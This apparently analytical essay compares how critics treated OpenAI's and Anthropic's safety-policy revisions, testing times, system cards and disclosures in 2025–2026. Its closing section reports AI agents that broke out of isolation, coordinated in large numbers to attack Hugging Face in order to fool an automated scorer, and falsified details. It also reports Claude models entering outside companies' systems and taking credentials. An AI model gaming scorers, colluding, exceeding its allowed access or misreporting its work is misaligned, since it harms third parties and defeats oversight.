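A second accusation concerned security. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, including by employees. Anthropic narrowed this requirement on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that the requirement no longer covered theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor and described these employees as "sophisticated insiders".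 He wasn't convinced, because Anthropic hadn't explained which systems it meant and nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get access to them.

The security change was more serious than the ASL-4 one, and Lovely agreed when a reader raised it. Anthropic had relaxed a rule just before having to comply with it. Even if the exception covered few employees, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would have met the old requirement.

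### Reactions in 2025

OpenAI's revision got more press attention. By the next day, Goldman and Kahn had responses from eight experts, though several worked on other problems with technology and wouldn't count as part of the safety community. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause about competitors showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", but he meant AI companies in general. Neither mentioned Anthropic's earlier clause in the remarks Fortune printed.

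People who followed safety frameworks closely were more positive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall to see the framework updated, and noted that OpenAI wasn't strictly required to do this work. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, thought the new framework was better than the old one, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he called it "totally inadequate", especially against models that act against their makers' intentions.

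Stein-Perlman even liked the clause about competitors. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a competitor, but thought a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than nothing. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. He called the new wording on audits weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored its earlier promise.

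In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new rules for High and Critical models a "rather large retreat", although he thought they changed little in practice, since OpenAI had always planned to use safeguards to reduce high risks. He objected strongly to dropping persuasion from the framework, because an AI that could persuade people of almost anything could convince them not to stop it. He understood the reasoning behind the clause about competitors but wanted OpenAI to name the competitor and let a trusted third party compare the two companies' safeguards.

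The complaints about Anthropic came just as quickly but seem to have stayed mostly on forums and in newsletters. Greenblatt posted on 23 May, the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. Like Adler, he accused a company of quietly weakening its rules but also said he appreciated some of its work.

One reader of Lovely's article called Anthropic's conduct bad but said every other company was far worse, because the others neither admitted the risks nor had reasonable safeguards. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had published a framework about many of the same risks five weeks earlier. The reader also thanked Lovely for exposing the problem, so the comment was at most mildly lenient toward Anthropic.

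It's hard to say which company's changes were worse. OpenAI rewrote much more of its framework, and removed tests for a whole category of risk just before releasing o3, a powerful model. Anthropic made a smaller change, but to a security requirement that was about to take effect. Specialists criticised both companies and made only modest demands of either. OpenAI got worse press, but largely from people outside the safety community.

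### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. It left this statement out of version 3 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of its old promises are now in the second group.

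| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required for more dangerous future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Explain how Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | No such requirement, though the industry should make a "strong argument" once AI doubles the pace of progress |
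| Public reporting | System cards | System cards, plus Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the danger from all its public models and from internal ones it thinks add significant risk, and has to explain why it is going ahead. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, though it does not promise to meet them. Anthropic said it would try to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same.

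#### The case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it on LessWrong the day it came out. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argued that a safety policy works best when it sets goals a company can reach with a lot of effort. The old RSP had done this for jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. Many teams at Anthropic had to cooperate to make the models harder to trick, and Karnofsky believed they wouldn't have done so without the policy.

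People generally took the next level to require protecting model weights from government hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it so soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

He also thought the policy encouraged bad risk assessments. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to meet impossible requirements or stop, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Without that penalty, he argued, the company could report risks more honestly.

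Karnofsky expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He didn't rule out a future pause but didn't want to commit to one in advance. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies, and he wished the original RSP had given less of an impression that Anthropic was promising one.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives is good, but it also applies to the new policy. Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports and chooses its own goals, so it still has commercial reasons to play down a danger. It now has less to lose by admitting a danger, but it can also release the model anyway.

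Williams and Freund weighed the same trade-off. At first they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. Releasing a model despite a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a Risk Report that admitted the danger and defended the release would cause much less alarm. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

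On closer study, they decided that Anthropic had three realistic options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and report more about its risks. They preferred the third. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they didn't think it had given up much. They still wanted Anthropic to make more unconditional promises, for example on minimum safety staffing, and to push harder for regulation, since Anthropic itself argued that no company could solve the problem alone.

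#### Had Anthropic made a promise?

Many critics cared less about whether version 3 was sensible than about what Anthropic had led them to believe. Oliver Habryka wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He said they told him this when he pressed them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities. They dismissed that understanding as vague and told him to hold the company to the RSP instead.

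Habryka couldn't produce those private conversations, but he did point to a public exchange. Someone had complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said he had only meant that the RSP stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His original reply can be read that way, but it would have been very reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic.

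Better evidence came from Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, who thought the quotation from Hubinger was a bad example but agreed with much of the complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the policy's text and many employees' statements, including his own, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism. Thomas had little to gain from admitting this and supported version 3, so his account is hard to dismiss as hostility to the company.

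Thomas also revealed that staff had been able to read early discussions of something like version 3 since January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic's spokesperson assured Lovely that the company was rigorous about updating its commitments. Both statements can be true, but readers of Lovely's article would have wanted to know that Anthropic was already considering a much looser approach.

Few people accused Karnofsky himself of misleading them. Habryka said that Karnofsky had always been clear with him about how firm the policy was. Another commenter disagreed and quoted an earlier paper in which Karnofsky had written that companies would delay AI development if necessary. Karnofsky replied that the paper also discussed escape clauses, and that he had always expected the main benefits to come through regulation.

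#### Harsh words and mild demands

Hardly any of the critics wanted Anthropic to restore the old promise. Habryka called the original RSP unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. He did want Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the RSP.

Chris Painter of METR gave TIME a restrained comment, even though METR had first proposed this kind of policy. He said Anthropic was moving to "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with what AI could do, and he took this as more evidence that society was unprepared. He liked the plan to publish risk assessments and safety goals, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

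Mowshowitz sounded betrayed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for admitting that it wouldn't keep its promises, which he considered much better than breaking them silently later. But he still thought it had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He wrote that Anthropic now had only intentions, and that its employees should stop calling them commitments.

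Others were more critical. Tegmark mocked Anthropic for asking people to trust its promises and then dropping them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said he had never believed in the RSP and asked people to notice how often his cynicism proved right. Mowshowitz observed that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as walking back its core safety promises. Gizmodo connected the change to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that week over military uses of its models, but acknowledged that Anthropic might have made the change anyway.

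### Did OpenAI do the same in 2026?

A good comparison for version 3 would be a new Preparedness Framework in which OpenAI dropped a similarly important promise. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one as of early December 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models but doesn't replace the framework.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

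OpenAI is also rewriting the framework itself. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It paused some work and slowed the model down. Eleven days later it announced the rewrite. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason was that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

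OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's new safeguards to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

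The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at this point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Stein-Perlman had warned at the time that the company hadn't yet worked out what those would be, and Mowshowitz knew of none that seemed likely to be enough. OpenAI had to set the standard for its most dangerous category when it already had a model that needed to meet it. Anthropic had the same temptation in May 2025, when it relaxed its security rule just before releasing Opus 4.

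We can't yet say whether OpenAI gave in to that temptation in its new framework. OpenAI's safeguards improved in 2026, and it slowed a model down while its written policy still called for a halt. In February, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but gave up its promise to pause. So critics who were harsher about Anthropic's change than OpenAI's were responding to different acts.

Both companies' more ambitious promises may still depend on public pressure, because the law may not cover them. Each company now has a separate document showing how it complies with rules such as California's SB 53: Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

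### Did the same critics treat both companies alike?

OpenAI's April 2025 revision and version 3 of Anthropic's RSP are the closest comparison, because both were major rewrites and several people responded to both.

| Change | Who criticised it, and when | What they asked for | Credit for openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Adler, Marcus and Tegmark by the next day; Mowshowitz after 17 days; Stein-Perlman | Independent checks, more information about security | Yes, from Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz; Adler welcomed the update |
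| Anthropic's ASL-4 promise, May 2025 | Lovely, on the day of the release | Clearer notice of important changes | Little |
| Anthropic's security rule, May 2025 | Greenblatt, nine days after the change | No specific remedy | None for the change, though he appreciated the safeguards |
| RSP version 3, February 2026 | Habryka and others on LessWrong; Painter; Williams and Freund within three weeks; Mowshowitz after 36 days | An end to talk of "commitments", more unconditional promises, a stronger push for regulation | Yes, from most of them |

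Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's first framework exceeded his expectations. When he reviewed the second version on 2 May 2025, he considered it a step backwards but praised OpenAI for making clear that it wasn't really committing to anything. He praised Anthropic for much the same thing a year later. He also warned in both reviews that reality doesn't grade on a curve, so neither company could excuse itself by pointing to worse competitors.

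Mowshowitz was angrier with Anthropic, though. He devoted a whole post to its broken promises before he discussed version 3 of its policy on the merits, while his review of OpenAI's framework was mostly about thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic had promised more than OpenAI, and its employees had used the promise to answer critics. Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI's leaders had not earned his trust, so their retreat probably disappointed him less. He could have held both companies to the same standard and still been angrier with Anthropic.

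OpenAI's broken promises got less attention. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored its promises about independent audits and about testing models fine-tuned for misuse while those promises were still in its framework. Stein-Perlman discussed the testing lapse only in a footnote. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, and did so before it had to decide whether to keep it. In that respect Anthropic was more honest than OpenAI, although the promise it dropped was much more important.

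A reader of Mowshowitz's post on version 3 complained that the community was punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than it was punishing OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". This was too harsh on OpenAI. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI's framework still required a halt at the Critical level. Still, if critics are angriest at companies that make large promises and then admit they can't keep them, other companies may promise less.

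The reactions to the clauses about competitors are the best evidence that anyone treated OpenAI more harshly for the same thing. Anthropic broadened its clause first and on looser terms, yet Marcus condemned OpenAI's clause without mentioning Anthropic's. But he may not have known about it, and he was already one of OpenAI's fiercest critics. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, who studied these policies closely, both saw some merit in OpenAI's version.

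## How were rushed or poorly documented releases received?

Critics make three different complaints about how AI companies release models. They say that a company left too little time for testing, that it published the system card late or not at all, or that it concluded the model was safer than its reported test results showed.

Some of these complaints are easier to check than others. Anyone can notice that a system card is missing. Outsiders usually learn how long testing took only if a tester or the company tells them. To show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the tests, a critic has to read the card closely, and the company has to have published enough detail to reveal the problem.

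### Too little time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

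When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, a weak answer given that OpenAI had just removed some testing requirements from it. The company did better that summer with GPT-5. It answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results of its pre-release tests weren't misleading. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR called the evaluation a big step forward in assessing the risk of losing control of a model.

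Anthropic faced a similar complaint when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to its system card, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version over three working days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, didn't have enough time to reach a formal assessment, because Opus 4.6 so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had criticised OpenAI in the past for testing models too briefly, and that now even Anthropic was releasing a model every month or two and giving outsiders only days, which he called too little time. Anthropic seems to have been short of time again with the next Opus model, Opus 4.7. It asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a draft of the system card's alignment section. According to allthings.how, the review noted that staff had put the assessment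 together under time pressure, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

The OpenAI story drew a larger and angrier reaction, but it came from insiders who spoke to a major newspaper, and it described a striking fall in testing time, from six months to a few days. Anthropic's three days appeared in one line of a very long document. The two figures also measure different things, because Anthropic's covers only one outside institute's testing, and nobody has published how long each company's own staff spent testing. Neither company appears to have promised a minimum testing period in response. The one critic who clearly discussed both cases made the same objection to both.

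### A missing system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, three days after the reports about shorter testing. The model beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but had no system card. A spokesperson said there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

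Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. When the company later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems said the model raised substantial safety questions, but not the same ones as a frontier model. OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

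OpenAI's defence is partly reasonable. Readers may learn little from a full system card if the new model can't do anything dangerous that earlier models couldn't. But OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier models, and nobody else could check those decisions without test results.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have launched a comparable model without a card, and it publishes cards even for Haiku, its line of small models. People who criticised only OpenAI for a missing card were therefore responding to a real difference in conduct.

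### Two disputed conclusions on the same day

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Each company had to decide, without a decisive test, whether its new model had a dangerous ability, and each concluded that it didn't. The two releases make an unusually good comparison because several people commented on both and neither company's critics had already tired of the subject.

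| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed question | Can it work alone for long periods? | Can it do an entry-level researcher's whole job? |
| Basis for answering no | Indirect tests and expert judgement | Mainly a survey of 16 employees |
| Length of system card | 33 pages | 212 pages, plus a report on sabotage of about 50 |
| Main complaint | OpenAI broke its framework, and so the law | Anthropic broke the spirit of its RSP |
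| Main demand | Apply the missing safeguards | Build better tests before the next big model |

#### The Codex allegation

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Such frameworks had been binding under SB 53 since January, so The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

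Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, but said that Codex hadn't shown it in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed.

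The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out the ability, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on tests of completing tasks alone. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

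In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz agreed with the watchdog, and saw a bigger problem in how inconsistently OpenAI handled uncertainty. OpenAI treated Codex as having High hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, a decision Mowshowitz praised. But on autonomy, it treated its uncertainty as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

#### The survey of Anthropic's staff

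Anthropic's RSP had special rules for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that they no longer helped Anthropic rule it out. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey, and reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could become such a replacement within three months, even with better tools.

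At first, five of the 16 had said that replacing a researcher was already possible or probably would be within three months. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-up had reminded them how much depended on their saying no. He also objected to Anthropic asking whether replacement was more likely than not, because he thought even a 10% chance should have triggered the stricter rules.

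Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the decision "crazy" and thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development for a while. He expected the same was true of OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, called the decision "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for Anthropic, since almost nobody was pressing AI companies to do better and Anthropic was at least asking for such pressure.

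Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also criticised how Anthropic had reached its decision, while acknowledging that the company had been open about it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, already a critic of OpenAI over SB 53, replied that this was valid but applied at least as strongly to OpenAI's decision about Codex. He asked for both companies to be held to the same standard rather than dismissing Brown's criticism as a rival's.

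#### Was the difference fair?

Mowshowitz judged the two models differently. He thought OpenAI had broken its rules, but that Anthropic had been right to release Opus 4.6 with its existing protections, even though Anthropic's process was "breaking down". This looks lenient toward Anthropic, because he had told both companies that they must rule a danger out, not just call it unlikely.

What each company had done justifies part of the difference. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the line, Anthropic would have needed the security it already had and a written case that it had made the risks of a misaligned model acceptable. Its sabotage report covered much of what that case would have required. OpenAI's critics said it had not put the required safeguards in place at all. Mowshowitz also harshly criticized Anthropic for still having only a preliminary account of the biological dangers that would call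 for its next safety level. He considered this practically a violation of its policy.

The consequences differed more than the criticism did. OpenAI faced national press coverage and the possibility of millions of dollars in fines, although California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Mowshowitz thought fines of that size were too small to have delayed the release by even a day. The complaints about Anthropic's Opus 4.6 seem not to have spread much beyond people who read system cards.

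One reason may be how the companies wrote their legal promises. In a later list of complaints about Anthropic, Calvin said the company was the first to create a separate, weaker document for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The Codex dispute was largely about internal use, so critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over conduct that Anthropic had apparently left out of its legal document.

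The Codex complaint also lasted longer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that a model had plainly worked alone for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The break-in involved newer models, so it doesn't prove that Codex had the same ability in February. But it made OpenAI's reliance on indirect tests look much riskier.

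Scrutiny of Anthropic was slower and more technical. Anthropic repeated its argument about Opus 4.6 in its first Risk Report, and METR (2026) reviewed that section in May. METR agreed that the risk was very low in light of what had emerged since the report, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

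### What Anthropic left out of its August report

That warning soon became relevant. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its second Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Doubling matters because of a threshold in the RSP. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

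METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

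Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but it gave readers a firm-sounding "not yet" about a threshold the company privately thought it might have passed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

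METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast. This estimate is for October, so it can't by itself show that the August statement was wrong.

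Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who now oversees the RSP, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's earlier, lighter review of another section but removed nothing.

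Critics were fairly gentle. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave Anthropic "kudos" for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, though he wanted fewer. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Kelsey Piper, however, called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a severe demand that Mowshowitz endorsed so that lawmakers could see the full report. Piper had exposed OpenAI's secret agreements in 2024, so she has pursued hidden information at both companies.

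In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Soon after the review, in an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

There is no close OpenAI equivalent to this case. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR tested the model and asked OpenAI about it, but didn't compare public and private versions of an OpenAI report. The finding against Anthropic was possible because Anthropic wrote a detailed report and let an outsider see the figures behind it. A similar understatement by OpenAI might have gone unnoticed.

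### Whether to release at all

Anthropic's critics also have an older complaint, which is more about how powerful its models are than how it tests them. Some people believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning the level of the best models available. *Asks for Anthropic*, a 2024 LessWrong post, requested, among other things, that the company confirm the RSP had replaced an old policy against public launches that meaningfully advanced the frontier. A commenter went further and accused Anthropic of "silent reneging".

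It's hard to say how firm the promise was. The post treats it as a former policy, while Anthropic employees had dismissed it to Habryka as too vague. Anthropic doesn't follow such a policy now. In October 2026 Amodei argued that Anthropic's efforts to raise the industry's standards work far better if it is at the frontier. Even if the old promise was informal, Anthropic could have prevented much of the dispute by stating clearly when its policy changed.

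In the 2024 discussion, a long list of complaints also came from a friendly critic, who considered Anthropic the best leading AI company on safety and wrote to it because it was the most likely to listen. The critic's list for any other company would have been longer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that many of the requests were impractical and that a loud minority made the AI safety community the most hostile environment he spent time in.

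A commenter replied that Anthropic's plan was hard to defend because it amounted to "periodic vibe checks" by its staff. Raemon, who had asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI jobs, thought this summary was unfair but had some truth in it. The summary looks more accurate after the survey about Opus 4.6.

This dispute has no clear counterpart at OpenAI either. People complained that OpenAI tested its models too quickly, but they weren't holding it to a promise to keep its best models off the market.

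Anthropic did hold back its best models in one important case. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave access to selected organisations instead of the general public. Amodei later included the delay in a list of decisions that he said had made people safer at a large commercial cost. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed the decisions had been costly but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. He didn't say whether the Mythos delay was one of those.

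The delay in releasing Mythos is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic rushes every model to market. It is weaker evidence that the company has slowed down, because its staff could use the model in the meantime. This internal use matters because, as METR's study later showed, models that Anthropic hadn't released made the acceleration of its research much clearer.

The closest match at OpenAI is a small one. The company initially kept GPT-5.3-Codex off its general developer platform, turned off the model's internet access by default and gave trusted security experts wider access. In the same post where he accused OpenAI of breaking the law, Mowshowitz thought these restrictions were wise and noted that they were tighter than Anthropic's on its own coding tool.

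### Do longer documents attract more criticism?

Anthropic might get more criticism because it publishes more. Including the sabotage report, its documents on Opus 4.6 ran to about 260 pages, compared with 33 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A critic who found faults at the same rate per page would find about eight times as many in Anthropic's documents, even if the companies had behaved identically. OpenAI's shorter system cards might attract fewer complaints, but ones that are easier to repeat.

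We can test the first part by asking how critics learned the most important fact in each case.

| Complaint | Source of the key fact |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter testing | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times |
| No card for GPT-4.1 | The card's absence, which OpenAI confirmed |
| Missing Codex safeguards | A note in OpenAI's system card |
| Three days of outside testing for Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's system card |
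| The survey of 16 employees | Anthropic's system card |
| The understated speed-up | Figures that Anthropic showed METR |

Anthropic supplied the evidence for all three complaints against it, while OpenAI clearly supplied the evidence for only one of those against it. Mowshowitz wrote that he criticised Anthropic much more than he would have if it had run fewer tests or shared fewer results. He tried to correct for this by calling Anthropic's card far better than its competitors' and by counting OpenAI's silence against OpenAI. A count of his complaints alone would miss both corrections.

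The second part is only half right. The headline "OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report" states the whole complaint, whereas the problem with Anthropic's survey takes several paragraphs to explain. Mowshowitz also remarked that an apparent breach of the law is much easier to communicate. But the Codex charge was simple because it alleged a breach of the law. It didn't come from a gap in the card, since OpenAI had disclosed the problem itself in a note explaining what it had meant its framework to require.

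News coverage for a wider audience can obscure complaints about Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with METR's finding that the company was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding is simpler than the complaint about what Anthropic had left out in August, and readers may find it impressive as well as alarming.

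More disclosure doesn't necessarily bring harsher criticism. In its 186-page August Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that a gap in one of its misuse filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company had volunteered alarming information and thought moderately better of it, assuming that it hadn't hidden anything worse. He gave OpenAI some of the same credit over Codex. He worried that critics were punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them, but still concluded that it had probably broken the law.

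## How were agent break-ins and slowdown pledges received in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nine days apart that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 30 November, leaders of both companies proposed limits on AI development within hours of each other. These events make a better comparison than most because public attitudes had little time to change between them. Over a year or more, people could respond more or less harshly because they had come to expect more of AI companies, grown more afraid of AI or only just started following the subject. However, Anthropic's disclosure came second, when readers could already compare it with OpenAI's more dramatic case.

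### What the agents did

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. It then let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spend six days investigating at its offices. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were in contact with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical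 and outside their task, but over 90% of those active at its height joined in anyway. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications by the agents.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most serious, in which Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 real systems, including a security company's. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into one company but stopped after identifying the target as real.

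While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that it had missed, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
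| Scale | About 700 agents attacking together | Six separate runs in the first three incidents, plus the January case |
| Outside organisations entered | One | At least four |
| Known harm | Deep access to Hugging Face's systems | Stolen credentials, access to company data, 15 systems affected in one incident |
| Test environment | The models broke out of it | Someone had left it connected to the internet by mistake |
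| Missed warnings | A team noticed unauthorised communication in late May | Nobody noticed the earliest incident for about seven months |
| Outside investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices | An eight-week agreement with METR |

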